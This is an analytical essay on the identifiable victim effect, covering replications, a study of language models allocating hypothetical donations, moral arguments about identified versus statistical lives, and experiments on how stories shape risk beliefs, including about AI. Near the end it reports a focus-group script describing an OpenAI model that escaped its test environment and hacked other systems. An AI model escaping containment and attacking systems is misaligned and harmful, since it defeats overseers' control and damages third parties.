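A 2016 meta-analysis combined 41 effects from 13 articles. The average correlation between identifying victims and helping them was r = .05. This is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.10, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If gifts had a standard deviation of $2, identifying the victim would add about 20 cents. The average correlation was r = .10 for single identified victims and slightly below zero for identified groups, which fits Kogut and Ritov's results.

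The gap between the girl and the statistics in Small and colleagues' first experiment was about 0.9 standard deviations, nine times the meta-analytic average of d = 0.10. Small samples make such a discrepancy likely. An experiment with 30 people per group has about a 7% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.10, and a difference must reach about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. Any significant result in the right direction would therefore exaggerate a true effect of that size at least fivefold. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,570 people per group.

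If journals mostly publish significant results, the average effect across published experiments will be too high. The meta-analysis found no serious sign of this. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed the same experiments and found moderate evidence of publication bias. After correction, the average effect was r = .002, and the data were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

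Maier and colleagues' figure of .002 comes from robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits several statistical models and averages their estimates, giving more weight to models that predict the data better. Some of these models assume that the effect is exactly zero. An analyst who starts from even odds and finds the data 15 times as probable under no effect ends up about 94% sure that there is none. If the remaining 6% goes to a model with an effect of .05, the average is .003, although neither model predicts an effect of that size. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects to the method on these grounds, arguing that an estimate near zero does not by itself show that an effect is absent. The objection is fair, but it applies more to the average than to the 15-to-one ratio, which is the stronger evidence against the effect. That ratio, however, depends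 on which effect sizes the analysts considered plausible beforehand.

Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues, using hypothetical gifts, and found no effect. Identification explained 0.0% of the variation in gifts, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.3%. This result contradicts the large original effect but is compatible with the small one in the 2016 meta-analysis (d = 0.10), which would explain 0.25% of the variation.

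Another replication, published in 2024, repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 1,835 Americans instead of the original 112 students. Participants offered about the same hypothetical amount for one child as for eight, whether or not they saw names and pictures. In an added condition, the children were Russian, and participants offered them about 0.2 standard deviations less than they offered American or unidentified children. Identifying victims can therefore also reduce giving if donors learn that the victims are outsiders.

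Results outside the laboratory are similar. Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, mailed appeals to 25,797 previous donors to a charity. The letter about one identified victim did not raise significantly more than the letter about a statistical victim. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reported on a review of the field by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam. About 60% of the replications they found agreed with the original study. The identifiable victim effect was among the findings that did not hold up. It failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

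Identifying a victim may affect people's feelings more reliably than their donations. In most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), a picture or story of a child made people more emotional but did not make them willing to give more, and in one experiment they were willing to give less. A risk assessor should not assume that an audience moved by a victim's story will pay more to prevent the harm.

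### Would real money make a difference?

Defenders of the effect can point out that both replications asked about imaginary gifts. Participants gave up no money by saying "$5", and people who choose the maximum for every appeal cannot show a preference. In the 2024 replication, the average offer was about $3 out of $5, and in one condition 36% of participants offered the full amount. The 2016 meta-analysis gives this defence some support. The average effect was r = .08 in experiments that collected real money, and it was not clearly above zero in those that only asked about intentions.

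But the difference between real and hypothetical gifts was not itself significant in that meta-analysis. Kogut and Ritov's first experiment also used hypothetical gifts and found a large effect, so the effect can appear without real money. And Lesner and Rasmussen asked real donors for real money.

A more recent experiment with real money had mixed results. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, showed 460 people one of three videos about drought and hunger in Somalia, each about five and a half minutes long. One told the stories of individual Somalis, one presented charts, and one combined the two. Viewers could then donate any part of a $2 bonus. They gave an average of $1.02 after the stories, $0.86 after the charts and $0.75 after the combination. The 16-cent gap between stories and charts is in the direction expected from the identifiable victim effect, but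 only the difference between the stories and the combination was statistically significant.

That result resembles the third experiment by Small and colleagues, in which statistics beside a child's story reduced gifts to the child. A fundraising experiment by the charity Freedom from Hunger had a different result. Its standard letter told the story of one person the charity had helped, and some donors received a version that added scientific evidence about the programme's impact. *The effect of effectiveness* reports that the evidence changed neither the average gift nor the share of people who gave, although previous large donors became more likely to give. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* suggests that large donors care more about impact, while an analytical message may distract small donors from the emotional one. Figures on a programme's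 results also give donors a reason to think a gift will help, whereas figures on the scale of a famine can make it look useless.

Another defence is that the effect exists only for some people or in some moods, and averaging hides it. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found it among people in a negative mood but not among people in a positive one. *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly* (2025) suggests that it is limited to people who think it right to favour their own group, and reverses among people who value impartiality. Either could be true, but researchers who test enough conditions will find some that seem to matter by chance. The 2016 meta-analysis examined 15. If none of them made a difference and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one looked significant. The condition with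 the best support was the number of identified victims, but the replication with 1,835 people did not find that it mattered.

The average effect is therefore probably very small or absent. It may be larger in some settings, but nobody has yet shown that they can predict which ones.

### Language models as donors

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many charity appeals. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested 16 models from nine organisations in March and April 2026, running 51,955 trials across ten experiments. In the basic experiment, a model reads about either a named child or a large population in need and decides how many whole dollars of a hypothetical $5 to donate. It then rates ten feelings, such as distress and compassion, from 1 to 7.

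Over 3,726 trials of this experiment, the models allocated an average of $4.06 to identified victims and $3.79 to statistical ones, a pooled effect of d = 0.223. This is close to the human effect for single victims, which the 2016 meta-analysis reported as a correlation of r = .10, equivalent to a d of about 0.20. Raiyan describes the models' effect as about twice the human one, but that compares the models' d with the human r.

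The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Identified victim | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
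| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

The dollar columns are easier to interpret than d. Models often give nearly the same answer every time, which makes the standard deviation small and d large. Claude Opus 4.6 has a d of −0.30 for a difference of five cents. The same problem weakens Raiyan's argument that alignment training, which teaches a model to give answers people approve of, strengthens the effect. The main evidence is that d rises from 0.47 in the base version of Llama 3 70B to 1.38 in the instruction-tuned version. In dollars, the gap only grows from 86 to 99 cents, so most of the increase in d comes from the tuned model's more uniform answers. However, the tuned model always gave the identified victim the full $5, so a higher limit might have revealed a larger gap.

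Asking the models to reason step by step increased the effect. Without that instruction, they gave identified victims 17 cents more than statistical ones (d = 0.15). When the prompt told them to think through the situation, the impact of the donation and the effective use of money, the gap rose to 42 cents (d = 0.41). Nearly all the increase came from larger gifts to identified victims. Only an instruction to reason about lives saved per dollar and total welfare removed the gap. Raiyan suggests that each step of a model's reasoning builds on the sympathy in the step before, but did not analyse the reasoning to test this.

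Models and people also responded differently to the lesson about the effect. Small and colleagues' participants closed the gap by giving less to the child. The models gave the identified victim the same amount as before but gave statistical victims 18 cents less, which widened the gap from 36 to 54 cents. Raiyan calls this a close match with the human result, and total giving did fall in both cases, but different victims received less.

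The models also gave less when there were more victims, averaging $3.29 for one victim and $2.38 for three million. When given full personal details, they gave about $3.60 whether the recipient was one person or a group of eight.

None of this measures how well a model judges probability. The task doesn't require the model to estimate how likely a famine is, how many people it will kill, or how much a gift would help. It has no correct answer, so researchers can't score the allocations for accuracy. A model could estimate the risk of famine perfectly and still give Rokia the full $5, or be unable to estimate the risk and treat both appeals equally. The distress ratings don't measure this either, since they too are text from the same model and also concern reactions to the appeal. To find out whether stories distort a model's estimates, a researcher would have to ask for probabilities with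 and without a story and compare both sets with what happened.

### One certain death or a thousand small risks

Small and colleagues were cautious about calling the effect a bias. They saw no correct amount to give to a person in need, so they claimed only that people are inconsistent, not that they give too much to one child or too little to the many. Some philosophers think favouring the identified person can be justified.

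Suppose a health service can afford one of two programmes. The first will save a patient who is otherwise certain to die. The second will remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from each of 1,000 people. Each prevents one death on average. If the risks in the second group are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody would have died without the programme, a 37% chance that one person would have, and a 26% chance that two or more would have. But if the 1,000 people have each taken one of 1,000 identical-looking bottles of medicine, and one bottle contained a fatal dose, exactly one of them will die without help.

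*Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, is a collection of essays on choices like this. One argument for saving the patient is that her risk is concentrated. On this view, the more a person stands to lose, the stronger her claim to help. The patient is certain to lose her life without help, while each of the others would lose only a 0.1% chance of living, so her claim is far stronger than any one of theirs. It also seems unfair to leave one person with all of the danger when a group could share it in amounts that most people accept in daily life.

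An aggregationist, someone who thinks benefits to different people should be added together, replies that 1,000 small risks add up to one death, and that the person who dies loses as much as the patient would. The argument from concentrated risk also applies no matter how many people are at risk. If a million people each face a 1 in 1,000 risk, about 1,000 of them will die, yet the patient still has a stronger claim than any one of them. A defender can avoid this result by giving concentration only limited weight, so that saving the patient is worth, say, two statistical lives but not ten, but then has to justify the choice of two.

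Contractualism offers a more systematic reason not to add claims together. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf, and many weak objections do not combine into a strong one. Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. On the *ex ante* (before-the-fact) view, people's objections depend on their prospects when the decision is made, so a 1 in 1,000 risk of death supports only a weak objection. On the *ex post* (after-the-fact) view, whoever is actually harmed has an objection with the full weight of a death.

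Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 would die. On the *ex post* version, the objection of a child who dies outweighs that of any child with a paralysed leg, so the government must choose the first vaccine. Frick thinks the government is allowed to choose the second, because it gives every child the better prospect and the government can justify the choice to each of them.

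Critics object that this reasoning could permit a lottery that selected a few people for lethal medical experiments, since such a lottery might also improve everyone's prospects in advance. Frick answers that each stage of a plan has to be justifiable when it is carried out. Once the lottery has picked someone, that person faces certain death and can object.

In the health service case, the *ex ante* version favours the patient. The aggregationist can reply that this version makes too much depend on what officials know. Suppose a laboratory test could reveal which of the 1,000 people has the fatal bottle. Before the test, everyone in the group has a weak claim, and afterwards one person has a claim as strong as the patient's. The test does not change who will die without help, but officials could keep the group's claims weak by not running it. An *ex ante* contractualist can answer that people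 can only justify their decisions using the information they have, though this does not explain why officials should be free to avoid the information. Frick does not think that justifiability to each person is the whole of morality, which leaves room for the number of lives saved to count too.

The *ex post* version treats the patient and the group more equally. If exactly one of the 1,000 will die, that person's objection is as strong as the patient's, and the health service faces a tie. If two would die, a contractualist might let the second death break the tie. The aggregationist replies that this is counting deaths after all, but only when the individual harms are equal. The *ex post* version is also hard to apply to ordinary activities. Suppose a vaccine spares ten million people a week of illness but is almost certain to kill one of them. It seems impermissible if that death is weighed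 against each person's week of illness separately. A contractualist can respond that a general ban on such risks would burden everyone far more than a week of illness. Aggregationists can permit the vaccine more easily, but they have to accept that enough minor illnesses could outweigh a death.

The second group in the table is either 1,000 people, exactly one of whom will die without help, or 2,000 people, exactly two of whom will die without help.

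| View | One patient or 1,000 people | One patient or 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up expected deaths | Tie | The 2,000 |
| Concentrated risk, without limit | The patient | The patient |
| *Ex ante* contractualism, taken alone | The patient | The patient |
| *Ex post* contractualism, with numbers breaking ties | Tie | The 2,000 |

All four views start from the same probabilities. Someone who favours the patient has no reason to think her illness is common or the risk to the others is below 1 in 1,000.

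The arguments also do little to justify giving more to Rokia than to the hungry millions, because the people described by the statistics in Small and colleagues' appeal were not facing a thinly spread risk. Many of them were already hungry, and some were probably in as much danger as she was, but donors had not seen their photographs.

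## How stories and statistics change beliefs, including beliefs about AI

Researchers who study beliefs ask people for estimates, preferably on questions that have a right answer, because donations do not show what people believe. Economists have asked such questions about invented products and companies. Experiments on AI risk have mostly asked people how worried they are or how likely a harm seems, and those answers are much harder to check.

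### What people remember a day later

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked people to judge imaginary products from their reviews by guessing how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive. Participants knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so without further evidence the best guess was 50%. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $30.

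Each participant judged three products. For one, they saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they saw a story, which was a single review with a description of the reviewer's experience. In one story, a restaurant serves a man called Justin stale fish and sushi rolls that fall apart, and he leaves determined never to go back. For the third, they saw no extra evidence. Participants made their guesses straight away and again the next day. The analysis covers 984 people.

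| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement away from 50%, same day | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average movement away from 50%, next day | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| People who recalled the type and direction of the evidence | 27% | 61% |

The published article, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), puts the overnight loss at 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

On the first day, people gave both kinds of evidence about the right weight. If only the ratings count and not the descriptions, Bayes' rule implies that guesses should move by an average of 22.0 points after the statistics and 18.7 after the stories. One review can justify moving a guess almost as far as a whole sample does. Someone who starts with no idea should drop from 50% to about 33% after one negative review, and to the same figure after learning that 4 of 13 reviews are positive. The person who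 saw the sample should hold the new estimate more firmly, so one further positive review should raise it only to about 38%, compared with 50% for the person who saw one review.

By the next day, both stories and statistics had shifted people's beliefs too little, but the stories had left them closer to the right answer. So remembering a story is not in itself a mistake. It helped here because each review was drawn at random, whereas newspapers don't pick their cases at random. A reader who sees a statistic and a striking exception to it on the same day might remember mainly the exception a week later. This is an extrapolation, because no participant saw both kinds of evidence about the same product.

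Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap to interference, in which similar memories compete with the one a person is trying to recall. Justin's sushi is hard to confuse with anything else, unlike a set of review counts. In further experiments, the gap grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six, and people remembered stories less well when the stories resembled each other. Emotion seems to matter less. People recalled 49% of stories with neutral descriptions, compared with 61% of stories whose details all matched the rating and 27% of statistics.

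Almost all of the gap between stories and statistics came from people forgetting the evidence altogether. Among those who correctly recalled its type and direction, statistics kept about as much influence as stories. The influence of statistics also lasted better when participants imagined a typical review while reading the numbers, even though the imagined review added no information.

These results probably apply more to newspaper readers than to professional risk assessors. Graeber and colleagues excluded participants who admitted writing the evidence down, which assessors should do. An analyst who reads hundreds of near-identical complaints about cloned voices may also forget individual stories as easily as figures. The gap is more likely to matter in meetings, where people argue from memory.

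### When a story turns out to be wrong

Early accounts of AI incidents are often unreliable. If detectives found that a human impersonator had called Sharon Brightwell, people who had read about the call would need to discard whatever they had concluded from it about voice cloning.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, tested how well people do this. They told 1,500 participants about imaginary companies, each with some positive and some negative analyst evaluations. Participants had to estimate the percentage of positive evaluations, again starting from 50%. They saw one analyst's recommendation, which had an even chance of being about a different company. The recommendation appeared either alone or with a paragraph of praise or criticism. Participants made a first estimate, learned whether the recommendation was about this company or another, and then estimated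 again. If it was about another company, the correct estimate returned to 50%.

People who had seen only the recommendation stayed an average of 1.3 points away from 50%, in the direction of the irrelevant evidence. Those who had also read or watched the story stayed 4.2 points away. The researchers then varied the experiment in several ways, and the table gives the remaining error in percentage points:

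| Version | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with story |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Correction on the same screen as the question | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Participants confirm that they have read the correction | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| Participants know beforehand that the evidence is irrelevant | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Neutral story | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The fourth row is the most discouraging because these participants knew from the start that the analyst was talking about another company, and the story still influenced them. Delivering stories by video instead of text increased the error from 3.3 to 5.2 points, but the extra effect of stories over bare recommendations did not differ significantly between the two formats.

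Musolff and colleagues suggest that a glowing description of a company brings other successful companies to mind, which changes the starting point from which people judge it. In their account, people who then see a correction take back what they had concluded from the recommendation but do not return to their original starting point. In support of this, people reported more vivid mental images after false stories. When they described the company aloud, the emotion in their voices also followed the direction of the story about twice as strongly as it followed a bare recommendation.

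The theory predicts that neutral stories do little harm, and the last row is consistent with this. Neutral stories added 0.9 points to the error, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.267). But that p-value implies a 95% interval that reaches about 2.4 points, as much as ordinary text stories added in the main experiment. Neutral wording may well help, but the experiment cannot rule out that it makes no difference.

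An error of 4.2 points is modest. A relevant recommendation should move an estimate by about 17 points, so people in effect gave the discredited one a quarter of its normal weight. They were also more confident after false stories than after false recommendations, although their estimates were worse. About a third of the effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them, so asking assessors whether they have disregarded a retracted case is not a reliable check.

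The "stories" in this experiment were also rather unlike Brightwell's. The researchers' example praises a company's leadership at length but doesn't describe a particular event or anyone who gains or suffers from one. A retracted account of a named victim might have a larger lasting effect because it is more vivid, or a smaller one because a factual error is easier to identify than a general impression.

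### When anecdotes outweigh figures

Stories are sometimes more convincing than statistics and sometimes less. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers that compared the two. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because the threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, was unrelated to health or affected someone else.

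This pattern is awkward for risk assessment, because severe threats are the ones people most need to judge well. *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014), an earlier manuscript by three of the same researchers, proposes an explanation that distinguishes between caring about a decision and feeling vulnerable. People who care about a decision usually think harder and pay more attention to good evidence. Feeling vulnerable also makes the decision matter more, but it makes the danger seem close and emotional, and anecdotes suit that state of mind better than statistics do.

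The researchers tested this with 293 people who had to choose car insurance for a long trip abroad. One policy had better customer satisfaction ratings, and a colleague's experience favoured the other. Raising the importance of the choice generally made people rely less on the colleague, but raising it by making them feel more vulnerable made them rely on the colleague more.

The researchers regard this as an error because the better of two options stays better however likely a person is to need it. That is true of two drugs for the same disease if they differ only in how often they work. It is less clear for insurance, because satisfaction ratings may come mostly from customers who never made a claim. A driver who expects to have an accident therefore has some reason to ask a colleague who has made one. Before calling it a bias to rely on an individual case, an assessor should check whether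 the statistic measures the outcome that matters.

A newer meta-analysis, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), found that narratives increased people's perception of environmental risks and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on circumstances. The 2020 results might have led one to expect statistics to do better, because many environmental threats seem distant and affect other people first. Both meta-analyses are about persuasion, and a persuasive anecdote may be typical or misleading. Averages like these also deserve some caution because the identifiable victim effect almost vanished once researchers corrected for publication bias.

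### Showing both together

Readers easily ignore numbers that are put next to a story to counter its influence. *Tailoring interventions to suit self-reported format preference does not decrease vaccine hesitancy* describes an experiment in which Betsch and colleagues first told people how often an imaginary vaccine caused side effects, then had them read ten personal stories from an online forum. People were less willing to get vaccinated when more of the stories reported side effects.

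The stories should have made very little difference. Suppose the official rate came from 1,000 vaccinated people, 200 of whom had a side effect, and nine of the ten people on the forum reported one. Combining the two groups gives 209 cases in 1,010 people, so the estimate should rise from 20% to 20.7%. Even that increase is probably too large, since people who felt fine have less reason to post.

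Stories can also change beliefs about likelihood and severity (probability and damage, in Kaplan and Garrick's terms) in opposite directions. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, cites a vaccination study in which narratives made side effects seem less likely but worse. Asking people only how "risky" something is would not reveal both changes.

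Showing statistics as pictures seems to reduce the influence of anecdotes. In *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) asked prospective jurors in Philadelphia and travellers at Detroit's airport to imagine having angina, a heart condition that causes chest pain, and to choose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty, a less invasive procedure. Everyone saw the cure rate for each treatment and read anecdotes from imaginary patients. Only some participants read anecdotes in which the proportion of successful patients matched the cure rates.

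When the cure rates appeared in ordinary sentences, 41% of participants chose bypass surgery after representative anecdotes and 20% after unrepresentative ones. Other participants also took a short quiz about the rates and saw them as a pictograph, a picture with a symbol for each patient. In that group, 38% chose bypass after representative anecdotes and 44% after unrepresentative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment that tested the quiz and the pictograph separately, the quiz had no effect, but the pictograph raised the share choosing bypass from 27% to 40%.

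The first experiment suggests that the picture did not simply make surgery look better, because people who read representative anecdotes chose surgery about equally often with and without the picture. The picture made choices less dependent on an arbitrary selection of anecdotes, but the experiment does not show that it made them correct. Patients can reasonably prefer a less invasive treatment with a lower cure rate, so it is hard to say what share of people should have chosen surgery.

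Even a balanced set of stories may have an effect. In another of Ubel's experiments, according to the same guide for decision-aid designers, people who read no testimonials were the most likely to choose surgery, at 58%. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* warns that a narrative written only to explain can still push readers in one direction. Its example is a decision aid that was meant to follow international standards on impartiality but focused on the good side of screening, left out any discomfort and gave readers no way to compare the positive and negative features of their options.

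Text can also explain a number without telling anyone's story. *Narrative visualizations* describes displays that combine icons with a written account of how the risk of catching a disease grows with the number of people one meets. The displays improved readers' understanding of the data and trust in it. The same approach might suit AI systems, where a tiny chance of harm per conversation adds up over millions of them.

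*From Statistics to Individuals* (Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues, 2026) presents a more ambitious design. A user in virtual reality starts with a bar chart and zooms in until each unit becomes a life-sized figure with its own details. In a version about bicycle accidents, the user can look around each accident site. One view shows that a fatal accident in heavy rain happened in a car park, a location missing from the structured data. Such details could help someone identify a hazard. Whether the design improves anyone's sense of scale is unknown, and earlier tests of charts that emphasise individuals were mostly inconclusive.

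In a summary republished by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Graeber and colleagues recommend adding relevant anecdotes that agree with the statistics, so that people remember the figures for longer. They also suggest presenting statistics shortly before people have to act, and using stories when there will be a delay.

It is hard to find an anecdote that agrees with the statistics, because different statistics can make different cases look typical. In the FBI's figures for AI-related crime, investment scams account for about 71% of the money lost but only 19% of the complaints. A story about a ruined investor would reflect how most of the money was lost but not what happened to most victims, so a writer has to decide which figure the story should help people remember.

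### Experiments on AI risk

Tabi Ward and colleagues tested short texts about four AI risks: facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each text had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading it.

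Concern rose after people read either text, and it ended up 0.06 points higher on the rating scale among those who read about an individual (p = 0.016). Given the sample size, that p-value implies a difference of at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is about as small as the average effect of identified victims on giving in the 2016 meta-analysis, before any correction for publication bias.

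Ward and colleagues also asked how vivid the texts were and how controllable the risks seemed. People found the individual stories more vivid. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points and perceived control for almost none. The researchers describe the effect as fully mediated by vividness because the remaining 0.02 points were not statistically significant. But the margin of error on that remainder is about 0.06 points either way, so a large part of the effect could still have another cause. The researchers also did not vary vividness separately, so something else about the individual stories could have made them both more vivid and more worrying.

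The most compelling text described a victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It was the only hypothetical story, and the others came from news reports. Readers can evidently be most worried by an event that has never happened, so worry may be a poor guide to probability.

Some critics of AI companies fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, some read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and some read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York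 Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

The table gives the average effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and a dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no result for that measure.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
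|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

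The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

For the capability question in their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. This wording combines two beliefs, since a reader could think AI capable of designing a weapon but doubt that anyone will use it for that. In the second and third experiments, they therefore asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact.

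Critics who worry about distraction could reasonably object that ratings don't measure what concerns them. A participant can raise both ratings at once, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a regulator has a fixed number of staff. The experiments make it unlikely that a few headlines about extinction cause readers to stop caring about bias. They provide much less evidence about how years of such headlines affect budgets and laws.

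The content of a text seems to affect people's views more than some features of its wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared texts that did and did not describe AI in human terms, and found negligible immediate effects on people's views. Texts explicitly about risks did change people's views within a single session.

Longer exposure can produce much bigger changes, at least in a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. Their median probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more (a correlation of −0.38).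 The respondents came to hear about AI risk and started at a median of 50%, so they are probably not typical of the public.

People whose estimates rose more also tended to become more confident (correlation 0.29). The researchers take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs rather than just reacting to the event. However, participants in Musolff and colleagues' study also grew more confident after false stories, even though their estimates got worse, so higher confidence is weak evidence that someone has learned something true.

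Language models can now write a different scenario for every reader. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), personalised simulations showed people how two long-term policy problems, one about satellites and one about science funding, could affect their own lives. The simulations made both risks feel closer, but they changed policy attitudes less reliably. Specific details made a scenario more concrete but also gave readers more to dispute. This complicates the lesson of the Linda problem, where extra detail made a description of a stranger more believable, because readers can easily spot a wrong detail about their own lives.

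Campaign groups run their own tests, mainly to find out what persuades people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation, had 1,063 Americans repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of four messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest and messages about existential risk ranked lowest, although a ranking cannot show that the low-ranked messages had no effect. They recommend vivid stories of present-day harm regardless of how common that harm is. This may be good campaigning, but it makes the base rate harder to learn. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups whose members recorded their reactions as they listened to arguments for AI safety rules. Warnings from technology executives did not convince conservatives that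 AI could cause a catastrophe. When a second round replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, both conservatives and liberals found the danger more plausible. The script changed in other ways too, so the incident may not explain the whole increase. Some increase in belief would be reasonable, because a real escape shows that one step of the scenario is possible, but it gives much less information about the steps between an escape and a catastrophe.

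### Checking the estimates

None of these experiments on AI compared people's estimates with what later happened, and most could not have done so. Ward and colleagues measured concern, which has no correct level. Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood, but a rating of 7 out of 10 is not a probability, and even in 2034 it will be hard to say whether it was too high. The Harvard audience gave probabilities, but a move from 50% to 70% brings an estimate closer to the right figure only if that figure is above 60%, and nobody knows whether it is.

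The experiments with invented products and companies are better tests of accuracy because the researchers knew the right answers. In those experiments, a story could help people keep a good estimate or leave them with a bad one, depending on whether it was relevant and fairly chosen. Researchers could easily run a version about AI by telling people about an incident, withdrawing part of the account and checking whether their estimates returned to their earlier level.

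For real harms, a story's effect on accuracy also depends on whether people already overestimate or underestimate the harm. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. If the same is true of AI, a vivid story that raises estimates will tend to make them less accurate for rare harms and more accurate for common ones. A campaign that makes the public more worried about everything could then make some beliefs more accurate and others less so, but a survey of concern would register both changes as successes.

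The FBI's annual count of complaints would allow a direct test. Researchers could show some people Brightwell's story, others the previous year's figures and others both, and then ask how many of every thousand complaints in the next report will mention AI (about 22 did in 2025). They could ask again a week later to see whether the people who saw only figures still remembered them. Once the next report came out, they could check which group had come closest.

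## Scenario exercises and forecasting accuracy

In the experiments so far, participants reacted to a story somebody else had written. In scenario planning, people invent the stories themselves, usually several about the same future. Companies and armies use it to prepare for events that their forecasts leave out. Its practitioners seldom promise more accurate probabilities. But managers who have spent a day imagining a collapse in demand still have to estimate demand afterwards, and the exercise may change their estimate.

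### Why planners write several futures

An oil company that plans around one price forecast is in trouble if the forecast is wrong. A scenario planner might ask its managers to describe one future in which producers cut supply and another in which drivers switch to electric cars, then check how the company's plans would fare in each. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted by Econlib (2006), describes consultants who ask clients "to imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would" and to work out what could cause each one.

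Many practitioners refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios. If a planner labels one scenario 60% likely, managers tend to plan for that one and forget the rest, which defeats the purpose of writing several. A detailed scenario also has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so an accurate probability would be tiny and would make the scenario look like a waste of time.

Planners can do without probabilities if some plan does well in every scenario, but often none does. If a new factory would earn $10 million in one future and lose $5 million in the other, it is worth building only if the first future has more than a one in three chance. If the planner doesn't give managers a probability, they will decide using one of their own, perhaps without noticing.

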